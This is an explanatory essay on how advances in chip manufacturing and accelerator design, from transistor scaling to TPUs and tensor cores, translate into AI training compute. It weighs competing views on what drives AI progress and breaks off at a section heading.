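# How better chips drive AI progress: from semiconductor manufacturing to machine-learning capability

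## How a faster chip becomes a larger training run

Modern AI systems such as chatbots are neural networks, which turn an input into an output by repeatedly multiplying and adding, using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs examples through the network, measures how wrong each output is, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens (words or parts of words), and the largest models train on trillions of them. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The research institute Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024.

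Over roughly the same period, the chips that do this arithmetic became faster, cheaper per operation and far more numerous. Better chips must account for some of the growth in training compute, but researchers disagree about how much.

### From transistor to accelerator

A chip is a set of electronic circuits on a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Its basic part is the transistor, which switches between on (1) and off (0). Circuits of many transistors can add and multiply binary numbers. Smaller transistors run faster and use less energy than larger ones, according to *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. More of them also fit on a chip. From the 1960s until the 2010s, the number of transistors on a single chip doubled roughly every two years, a trend known as Moore's law.

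Factories make transistors in bulk by a process close to photographic printing. Grunewald and Phenicie describe the steps in *How AI Chips Are Made*. The factory starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, typically 300 mm across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, develops the coating so that gaps appear in it, and etches away material through the gaps. It then repeats the cycle with other materials and patterns, for hundreds of steps in all. Each step treats the whole wafer at once, so trillions of transistors form together. Finally, a machine cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies, each holding one copy of the circuit. Some dies have defects. The share without defects is called the yield, and a low yield makes every working chip more expensive because the factory has paid to process the defective dies too.

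A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology, named by a figure in nanometres. The node determines how small, fast and power-efficient the transistors are. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, used a 90 nm node for early data-centre products (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, on a 3 nm process (Tom's Hardware, *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*). A designer can also get more transistors by making the die bigger, but only up to the largest area the printing equipment can expose at once. Nvidia's dies have reached that limit, so Rubin joins two of them in one component, with 336 billion transistors in total by Nvidia's count.

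An accelerator is a chip built or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing images. Google designed its tensor processing unit (TPU) for neural networks from the start. An accelerator does a very large number of identical, independent calculations at the same time, while the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer mostly works through varied instructions in sequence.

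### Why training is mostly matrix multiplication

Neural networks suit such a chip because nearly all of their arithmetic takes one form. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. A typical layer of a network holds its parameters in a matrix and multiplies a matrix of inputs by it. Here is a toy layer with four parameters, working on two tokens, each of which a row of two numbers represents:

```
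inputs       parameters      outputs
1  2           5  6          19  22
3  4     ×     7  8     =    43  50
```

The top-left output comes from the first row of the inputs and the first column of the parameters. A running total starts at 0, adding 1 × 5 brings it to 5, and adding 2 × 7 brings it to 19. The other three outputs are calculated the same way, so the whole product takes eight multiply-and-add steps. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers, so each step takes 2 FLOP and the product takes 16. In general, multiplying a matrix with m rows and k columns by one with k rows and n columns takes 2 × m × k × n FLOP, the formula in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021).

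None of the four outputs depends on another, so a chip with enough multiply-and-add circuits can work on all of them at once. Larger matrices also let the chip do more arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory, because doubling the sides of both matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four. This is a large part of why developers favour networks that consist mainly of matrix multiplication, according to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book How To Scale Your Model.

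Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, measured one layer of BERT, an early language model, on Nvidia's V100 chips. Matrix products made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. The rest of the time went on steps that do little arithmetic but move a lot of data. Even infinitely fast matrix multiplication would therefore have sped up that layer by a factor of only about 2.6. The software is now old, and Ivanov and colleagues themselves found ways to improve on it, but the gap between share of operations and share of time shows that a chip's arithmetic speed can be a misleading measure of its usefulness.

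That speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second, and it depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number and what each bit stands for. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

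### Two ways to count the same run

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute. The first looks only at the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the multiply-and-add steps. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. (The toy layer has four parameters and two tokens, and 2 × 4 × 2 is the 16 FLOP above.) Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how the error would change with each parameter. This takes two more matrix products in every layer, one for the layer's parameters and one for its inputs. The second is needed to continue the calculation into the layer before. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) lists the three products and reports that such layers account for over 90% of all operations in a model with 30 billion parameters.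 Each backward product takes as many FLOP as the forward one, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP, for a total of 6.

The formula is an approximation that leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which a transformer (the standard design for language models) compares the tokens of a text with one another. The omitted part grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model derives its ratio to the rest of the computation as the text length divided by eight times the width of the network. At a width of about 8,000, the omitted part adds an eighth to the total for a text of 8,000 tokens, and it equals the rest of the computation only at around 64,000 tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, the formula should count only the active parameters.

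The second method looks at the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

number of chips = hardware budget ÷ price per chip

Peak FLOP/s is the top speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet, and utilisation is the fraction of it that a real workload achieves. Utilisation is below 100% because circuits wait for data from memory or other chips, and because some calculations don't divide neatly among thousands of processors. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. For example, OpenAI trained its image model iGPT-L for roughly 2,500 V100-days. At a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the guide calculates 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Where the details of model and data are public, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, because estimates based on hardware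 usually depend on a guess about utilisation.

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, sets the two methods equal in its guide to transformer arithmetic, since both measure the same quantity. The chips and the training time then limit the product of model size and the amount of training data. A developer with twice the compute can double the parameters, double the tokens, or split the gain between them.

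Substituting the chip-count line into the hardware formula introduces price-performance, which is peak FLOP/s divided by price. It measures the speed that a dollar of hardware buys. An H100 at $30,000, the price Epoch AI uses for 2023, gives about 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. A chip can cost more and still have better price-performance. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the H100 cost six times as much at release as its 2016 predecessor, the P100, but does seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

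Peak speeds are not directly comparable when chips use different number formats. Rubin's peak for training is 3.5 × 10^16 operations per second, some 35 times the H100 figure above, but it applies to 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. By that rule, the move from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four, which a developer who still needs 16 bits will not get. Estimates of training compute seldom correct for this. Epoch AI, for example, counts 16-bit and 32-bit operations alike in its database.

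### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s (about an H100 at 16 bits), and runs them at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP

By the first formula, that is enough to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 23 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 (2020), 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra (both 2023). The largest run in Epoch AI's published findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about seven times as much as in the example.

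At $30,000 each, the chips cost $600 million, excluding the servers around them. The chips can still be used after the 100-day training run, so only part of that price belongs to the run. Spread evenly over four years, the price would come to about $41 million for 100 days.

The chips also need a continuous supply of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other loads in the building, which gives about 27.5 megawatts for the 20,000 chips. Only one factor changes at a time in the table.

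| Change | Training compute (FLOP) | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 × 10^25 | |
| Peak speed doubles, same price per chip | 1.4 × 10^26 | Utilisation stays at 40% |
| Price per chip falls from $30,000 to $26,000 | 8.0 × 10^25 | The developer can find 3,000 more chips, and power for them |
| Energy per operation halves, on a site with 27.5 megawatts | 1.4 × 10^26 | The developer pays for another 20,000 chips |
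| The run lasts 150 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | No other project needs the chips |

The conditions in the last column matter as much as the results. If memory is too slow for the doubled chip speed and utilisation drops from 40% to 30%, the run reaches only 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which is half the expected gain. If money was the limit, lower energy per operation reduces the electricity bill but does not make the run larger. The longer run yields more compute than the price cut does, but it does not come from better chip technology. Because the factors multiply, twice the speed, the lower price and the longer run together would give about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, three and a half times the original, and there is no obvious way to attribute the increase to any one of the three changes.

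### Five channels from the factory to the training run

Advances in manufacturing can affect this calculation in five ways. The most direct is by making each chip faster. A new process node puts more and faster transistors on a die, and designers use them to build more multiply-and-add circuits. Designers can also get more speed from the same transistors, for instance with matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one instruction.

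Cost per operation is a separate channel, because a faster chip may also cost more. It depends on the price of a wafer, the yield, and the chip designer's profit margin. Epoch AI values Google's TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, but Nvidia's chips at what customers pay Nvidia. The Nvidia figure therefore includes the designer's profit and the TPU figure does not, which explains part of the TPUs' apparent cost advantage. A chip's price can fall because the designer's margin shrinks, even if the chip is no cheaper to make.

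Energy per operation matters most where a data centre has a fixed supply of power. Smaller transistors help, and so can better management of the whole site. NVIDIA advertises a system that lets operators install up to 40% more GPUs within the same power budget, with what it says is minimal effect on performance. A site can therefore hold more chips without any change to the chips themselves, though the 40% is a vendor's figure for favourable conditions.

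Memory and the connections between chips affect utilisation because the arithmetic circuits need a steady supply of numbers, both from memory and from the other chips that share the work. Manufacturers have responded with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and with advanced packaging, which joins the pieces closely in one component.

The last channel is the number of chips that factories can make. The hardware formula divides a budget by a price, so it overstates how many chips a buyer can get when supply is short. Nearly all leading accelerators come from TSMC, their memory comes mostly from three companies, and the heads of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want to buy more chips than they can get, as Epoch AI notes. In a shortage, a new production line can add more to training compute than a better transistor.

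### Three views of what drives progress

One view is that cheaper computation drives AI progress, because manufacturing lowers the cost of an operation and developers respond by training larger models. Another is that most of the progress comes from specialised design, because matrix units and shorter number formats have sped up AI chips more than smaller transistors have. A third is that the main drivers are spending, which pays for more chips and longer runs, and better algorithms, which reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI leaned towards the spending explanation in 2023, when it wrote that hardware performance had played "a modest role".

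The dispute over whether to credit cheaper manufacturing or specialised design is about how much peak speed and price would have improved on an unchanged process node. The effect of spending is harder to separate from that of better chips. Training runs use far more chips than they used to, which may reflect companies' willingness to pay, but a company may be willing to pay $600 million for a cluster because each operation has become so cheap. Counts of chips and dollars don't show whether cheaper computation led to the higher spending.

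Neither formula covers the step from compute to capability. If better algorithms account for most of the gains in what models can do, even a full explanation of the growth in training compute would leave most AI progress unexplained. If transistors stop shrinking, factories fall behind demand, or a country loses access to the best chips, people who credit cheaper computation for AI progress should expect it to slow markedly, while those who credit algorithms have less reason to.

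## The case that cheaper computation drives AI progress

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI systems improve about as fast as their builders obtain faster computers. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a broader claim in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that general methods that exploit computation have beaten all others in 70 years of AI research, and that the "ultimate reason for this is Moore's law", by which he meant the exponentially falling cost of computation, whatever technology delivers it.

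Neither claim was obvious to the founders of the field. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s his adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were good enough for human-level AI and joked that the field instead needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

### Why each operation became cheaper

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points for the years 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975. On that line the number of components per chip doubled every year and reached 65,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of processing and packaging it, but the yield falls as the circuit grows, so at any time there is some number of components at which each one costs least. Moore's line tracked that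 number, not the most components that could fit on a chip, and he expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth by 1970. So Moore's law, which people now usually quote as a rule about transistor counts, began as a forecast about cost. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to 24 months, according to WikiChip, an online reference on chips.

Adding transistors to a chip doesn't automatically make it faster, but shrinking them can. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when an engineer shrinks every dimension of a transistor and lowers its voltage by the same factor. A factor of 1.4 halves the transistor's area and lets it switch 1.4 times as fast. Each switch uses energy in proportion to the capacitance (the charge the device stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. The capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the squared voltage by a factor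 of 2, so the energy falls by a factor of 2.8. Since the transistor also switches 1.4 times as often, its power falls by half. Two of the new transistors fit in the area of one old one and together give off the same heat.

Under Dennard scaling, each generation of chips could do 2.8 times as much switching with the same area and power. The table compares this with scaling at constant voltage.

| Change when dimensions shrink by 1.4 | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage fixed, clock speeds up | Voltage and clock fixed |
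|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Power per mm² | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Chipmakers stopped following the first column in the mid-2000s. A transistor turns on above a threshold voltage, and this threshold has to fall along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns fully off, and the current leaking through it grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold falls. Leakage eventually wasted so much power that designers stopped lowering the voltage at around one volt, and the clock speeds of ordinary processors levelled off at 3 to 4 billion cycles per second. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) observed that single processors had begun to hit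 a power limit and that most further growth came from putting several processor cores on one chip.

From then on, smaller transistors mainly helped programs that could divide their work among many circuits. Neural networks could do this, so they kept getting cheaper to run while much other software did not.

### Moravec's forecast

Moravec made his forecast while Dennard scaling still worked. He started from the retina, which in his estimate detects edges or motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. He then extrapolated the computing power that $1,000 buys. Its doubling time had shrunk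 from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. On that trend, home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

He also used computing power to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. General computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers still worked with about 1 MIPS because their budgets shrank and they moved from shared mainframes to cheap machines of their own. After 1990, the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years, programs began to read printed text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

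Moravec's hardware forecast looks good for GPUs. At Epoch AI's 2023 price for the H100, $1,000 buys about 3.3 × 10^13 operations per second at 16 bits, a third of his target seven years before his deadline. But that figure counts matrix operations, and Moravec had a general-purpose computer in mind. An eight-core desktop processor that runs at 5 billion cycles per second, with each core completing four instructions per cycle, reaches 160,000 MIPS, about one six-hundredth of the target.

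The brain estimate is much less certain. In a commentary on the paper, Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of neurons instead and got 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. That difference delays the forecast by less than seven years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, and by more than thirteen if it doubles every two years.

Moravec's clearest mistake was to underestimate how much developers would spend. He thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what people already do cheaply, so AI would have to wait for machines at around $1,000. He did foresee that large computers would train the systems and cheaper ones would run the copies, and he guessed that the training machines might be 1,000 times as powerful as the ones in the robots. The $600 million cluster in the earlier worked example has a peak of about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, some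 200,000 times his estimate for a brain. Falling prices made such a machine conceivable, but developers were also willing to pay far more than he expected.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided Moravec's example fields of chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they thought computing speed limited progress there. They had chosen problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason to expect progress on those problems to follow improvements in chips. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as terabytes of knowledge. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if computing power jumped overnight, but under the conditions of the time he considered it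 "the pacing factor for AI". Language models have since supported Moravec's view. They acquire much of their knowledge by training on text, so programs had lacked knowledge partly because they lacked computing power.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton also proposed a reason researchers keep underestimating computation. A researcher's computer hardly changes during a single project, so the obvious way to get better results is to build in what people know about the problem. This works for a while, but the gains level off, and the added knowledge tends to complicate the program and make extra computing power harder to use. Meanwhile, the price of computation keeps falling. With a doubling every two years, a dollar buys 2.8 times as much computation after a three-year project and about 180 times as much after fifteen years. By then, a simpler method that can use all of that computation has overtaken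 the one built on human knowledge.

Sutton argues that search, which examines many possibilities, and learning are the methods that can make use of more computation. In his first example, chess, IBM's Deep Blue used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed a similar pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

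Sutton picked these four cases because they fit, and he doesn't count the general methods that had plenty of computation and still failed. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that the lesson "keeps winning" but asks within which class of problems. In chess, Moore's law alone doesn't explain Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. By Moravec's figures, Deep Blue's general-purpose power was only about a thousand MIPS, but its custom chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a gain of about 3,000 times from circuits that could only play chess.

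### Old methods on graphics chips

Neural networks offer better evidence, because their main ideas came decades before their success. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that back-propagation, the method behind the backward pass, could train networks with several layers. More computing power "made good on the discovery" 26 years later, in the words of MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence*.

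Raina and colleagues measured how much faster a graphics card could train deep belief networks, an early kind of network with many layers. They compared an Nvidia GTX 280, which has 240 small cores, with a dual-core processor running well-optimised software. The main obstacle was copying data to the card. When a program copied two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices to the card, multiplied them and copied the result back, the multiplication took only 0.5% of the time. The researchers therefore kept all the parameters in the card's own memory throughout training. The card was then 13 times faster than the processor on their smallest network and 73 times faster on the largest, which had 45 million parameters. On the largest, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the processor needed nearly 35 hours. The card was only about ten times faster on networks that split the work into many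 small matrices.

Most earlier networks of this type had between 1.6 and 4 million parameters. Raina and colleagues could train one with 100 million in about a day on a graphics processor, instead of several weeks on a CPU. Both chips came from the same period, so the speed-up came more from a different arrangement of transistors than from a better process node. The computation was cheap because Nvidia already sold such cards in large numbers for video games.

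The result that convinced most of the field came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network now called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and trained on 1.2 million images for five to six days on two GTX 580s, which were again video-game cards. With five guesses allowed per photograph, the Toronto team's entry missed the right label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, and a single network had an error of about 18%. Assuming 30% utilisation, training one network took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 can now do in about twenty minutes. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote that their results would improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

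Large datasets arrived in the same years as usable graphics chips, but not because of them. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the team that collected ImageNet's 14 million labelled images was hardly thinking about neural networks. Training methods were also improving. AlexNet used a simpler function between its layers, which cut the time to reach a given error by a factor of six in one of the AlexNet team's tests. If chips, data and methods all improved together, we can't tell from the timing which of them mattered.

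An experiment from two years earlier comes close to isolating the effect of faster hardware. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained a plain network with ordinary back-propagation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s. They also distorted the training images slightly to add variety, a technique others had used by 2003. The new element was a GTX 280 GPU, which ran the training 40 times faster than a standard processor. Their best network misread 0.35% of the digits, half the error of a smaller plain network from 2003 and slightly below the 0.39% of the best more complicated method. Its training took 114.5 hours and would have taken about six months without the GPU. MNIST is an easy test, and the lead over the complicated methods is only four digits in 10,000, but neither new data nor a new algorithm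 can explain the improvement.

Training compute also grows with the number of examples, so a large dataset is of little use to someone who can't afford to train on it. Raina and colleagues complained in 2009 that researchers were using only a fraction of the examples they already had. Cheap chips also let researchers make more failed attempts, and they probably needed many to find training methods that worked.

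### Five fields measured

Evidence from outside neural networks supports the same conclusion. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope shows the performance gain associated with a tenfold increase in computing power. The Elo points in the table are units on the scale used to rate chess and Go players.

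| Field | Data points | Gain with 10 times the computing | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 per forecast length | Error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

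In every field, each performance gain of a given size required multiplying computing power by the same factor. Such progress quickly becomes unaffordable unless the price of computation keeps falling.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate. Thompson and colleagues therefore also compared the changes from one data point to the next. In that test, computing power explains only 3% of the variation in chess, 24% in Go and 18% in oil exploration, and among the weather forecasts only the three-day one still shows a statistically significant link. They consider the test too strict, because programmers need time to exploit a new machine. Their main argument for cause and effect is that practitioners run experiments. Weather forecasters, for example, let a calculation run for longer to see whether a bigger computer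 would help.

Two of the samples are also small. About 200 papers yielded only five protein models with usable computing figures, and the oil result comes from one company because data problems ruled out three others. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the share they attribute to computing power includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it. More computing power does not always mean cheaper computing power either, since spending in these fields rose by orders of magnitude over long periods.

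### The hardware lottery

Chips may also influence which ideas researchers pursue. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Ordinary processors pass data to and from memory through a narrow channel, which made the large matrix products that neural networks need very slow. For decades, most researchers took the poor results as evidence against the method. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

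This complicates Sutton's lesson, because a method may seem to make good use of computation partly because chips happen to suit it. Hooker points to capsule networks, which were designed to handle rotated objects better and run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models: chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect the rival approach of text diffusion. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Researchers also have some influence over hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that when they write algorithms and software for a new kind of chip, they help create the market that pays for it.

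## The case that specialised design drives the gains

The graphics cards that trained AlexNet had no parts designed specifically for neural networks. By 2017, both Google and Nvidia were making chips with circuits built only to multiply matrices. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has given figures to support the view that such specialised design matters more than smaller transistors. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), he broke down a thousandfold rise in the speed of Nvidia's chips over ten years and credited manufacturing with a factor of only 2.5.

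### The cost of an instruction

Before a general-purpose processor can carry out an instruction, it has to fetch it from memory, decode it and collect the numbers it applies to. Most modern processors also predict which instructions will come next and start on them early. All of this takes energy. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* gives the energy of adding two 32-bit numbers as 0.063 picojoules in a 28 nm circuit. A complete add instruction on a 28 nm ARM processor takes more than 250 picojoules, about 4,000 times as much.

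A circuit that can do only one job doesn't need to fetch instructions. Dally's group designed such a chip, Darwin, to compare DNA sequences. One step of the comparison takes 3.1 picojoules on Darwin and 81,000 picojoules on an Intel server processor, even though Intel's 14 nm transistors were three generations ahead of Darwin's 40 nm ones. DNA comparison suits a fixed circuit unusually well, but the example shows that a chip's design can matter far more than its process node.

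Moving numbers also takes more energy than calculating with them. By Dally's figures for a 45 nm process, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules. Reading one 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the circuit, 50 from a large memory elsewhere on the chip and 640 from a separate memory chip. A design therefore saves the most energy when it reuses each number many times after fetching it, as large matrix products allow.

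### A grid that multiplies matrices

Google first discussed special chips for its data centres in 2006 but saw little point in them, because the few programs that would benefit could run for free on spare capacity. In 2013 it calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run the neural networks that recognise speech. It then designed and installed the first TPU in 15 months, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). The chip only ran networks that Google had already trained (a task called inference), and Google bought GPUs for training.

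The core of the TPU is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbours in a steady rhythm. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) describes each cell as little more than a multiply-and-add unit with some logic to store and forward data. The idea was decades old, but no processor based on it had succeeded commercially before the TPU.

The toy layer from earlier, with its 2 × 2 matrix of parameters, shows how the grid works. The chip first loads one parameter into each of four cells, with 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row. The inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right each cycle. The first number of each token (1, then 3) enters the top row, and the second (2, then 4) enters the bottom row one cycle later. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its own parameter, adds the total from the cell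 above and passes the new total down.

| Cycle | Top left (5) | Top right (6) | Bottom left (7) | Bottom right (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | |
| 3 | | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

The four outputs (19, 22, 43 and 50) leave from the bottom row. Because of the one-cycle delay, each partial total arrives from above at the same moment as the matching input. With only two tokens, each cell is busy for two cycles out of four, but with 200 tokens the product would take 202 cycles and each cell would be busy 99% of the time. The chip reads each input from memory once, however many columns the grid has, and no partial total goes back to memory on its way down.

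Google's grid has 256 rows and 256 columns, or 65,536 cells. It runs at 700 million cycles per second, and each cell does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, which gives a peak of 9.2 × 10^13 operations per second. The chip reads each input once and uses it in 256 multiplications. The cells multiply 8-bit integers, and the chip adds up the products in 32 bits. Loading a new block of parameters takes 256 cycles, so the chip loads the next block while it works on the current one. The control circuits take up just 2% of the die.

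Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU, both of which Google used in the same data centres. They tested all three chips on six networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work.

| | Haswell | K80 | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 22 nm | 28 nm | 28 nm |
| Peak, trillion operations per second | 2.6 (8-bit) | 2.8 (floating point) | 92 (8-bit) |
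| Measured speed per die (Haswell = 1) | 1 | 1.9 | 29 |
| Measured speed per watt, whole server (Haswell = 1) | 1 | 2.1 | 34 |

The speeds are averages weighted by each network's share of Google's workload. With an unweighted average, the TPU is 14.5 times as fast as the Haswell and 13 times as fast as the K80.

Smaller transistors explain none of the TPU's lead, since it was made on the same node as the K80 and an older one than the Haswell. A larger chip doesn't explain it either, because the TPU's die was at most half the size of the Haswell's. But the grid accounts for only part of the lead. The TPU worked with 8-bit integers, which the K80 had no fast way to process. Google's developers also needed answers from one of the networks within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the K80 had to process small batches at 37% of its best speed, while the TPU reached 80% of its own. On one of the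 six networks, the TPU was no faster than the K80, because the grid spent most of its time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory.

A larger grid would not have helped. One network used matrices of 600 by 600 parameters, which the 256 by 256 grid covers in nine blocks. A 512 by 512 grid would need only four, but each block would take four times as long to load, so the total time would rise from 18 microseconds to 32. Much of the larger grid would hold no useful parameters, so a circuit for large matrices is worthwhile only if the networks contain matrices large enough to fill it.

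### Tensor cores

Nvidia instead added matrix units to a chip that remained programmable. Its V100, from 2017, has hundreds of these units, called tensor cores, alongside its ordinary cores. A first-generation tensor core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third. Each of the 16 outputs needs four multiply-and-add steps, so the whole operation takes 64 steps, or 128 FLOP. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the tensor core does them all in one clock cycle. An ordinary core does one step per cycle. In Dally's chart of Nvidia's chips, peak performance rises sixfold, from 21 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 125 trillion on the V100, although he assigns both chips to the same 16 nm generation.

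The matrix instruction also does more arithmetic for the energy spent on fetching and decoding it. GPUs don't execute instructions speculatively, so their energy overhead is much lower than an ordinary processor's, but Dally still puts it at 30 picojoules per instruction (all his energy figures assume a 45 nm process). The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures.

| Instruction | FLOP | Arithmetic (pJ) | With overhead (pJ) | Per FLOP (pJ) |
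|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-and-add | 2 | 1.5 | 31.5 | 15.8 |
| Four multiply-and-adds together | 8 | 6 | 36 | 4.5 |
| 4 × 4 matrix multiply-and-add | 128 | 110 | 140 | 1.1 |

Dally gives the overhead as 2000% for the simple instruction and 22% for the matrix one. These percentages aren't quite comparable, because the first is overhead divided by the energy of the arithmetic, while the second is close to overhead's share of the total. Calculated the first way, the matrix instruction's overhead would be 27%. The energy per operation falls by a factor of 14 with the matrix instruction. All of that saving comes from lower overhead, since the arithmetic itself takes slightly more energy per FLOP in the matrix unit.

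These figures also imply a limit on what a chip without instructions could gain over a GPU. If fetching and decoding take about a fifth of the energy, removing them saves at most a fifth. Dally said in a lecture in Singapore in May 2026 that the overhead of current GPUs had fallen to about 11% (transcript, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, 2026). Google's first TPU beat a GPU that had no matrix units, but later TPUs have faced stronger competition.

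### Fewer bits per number

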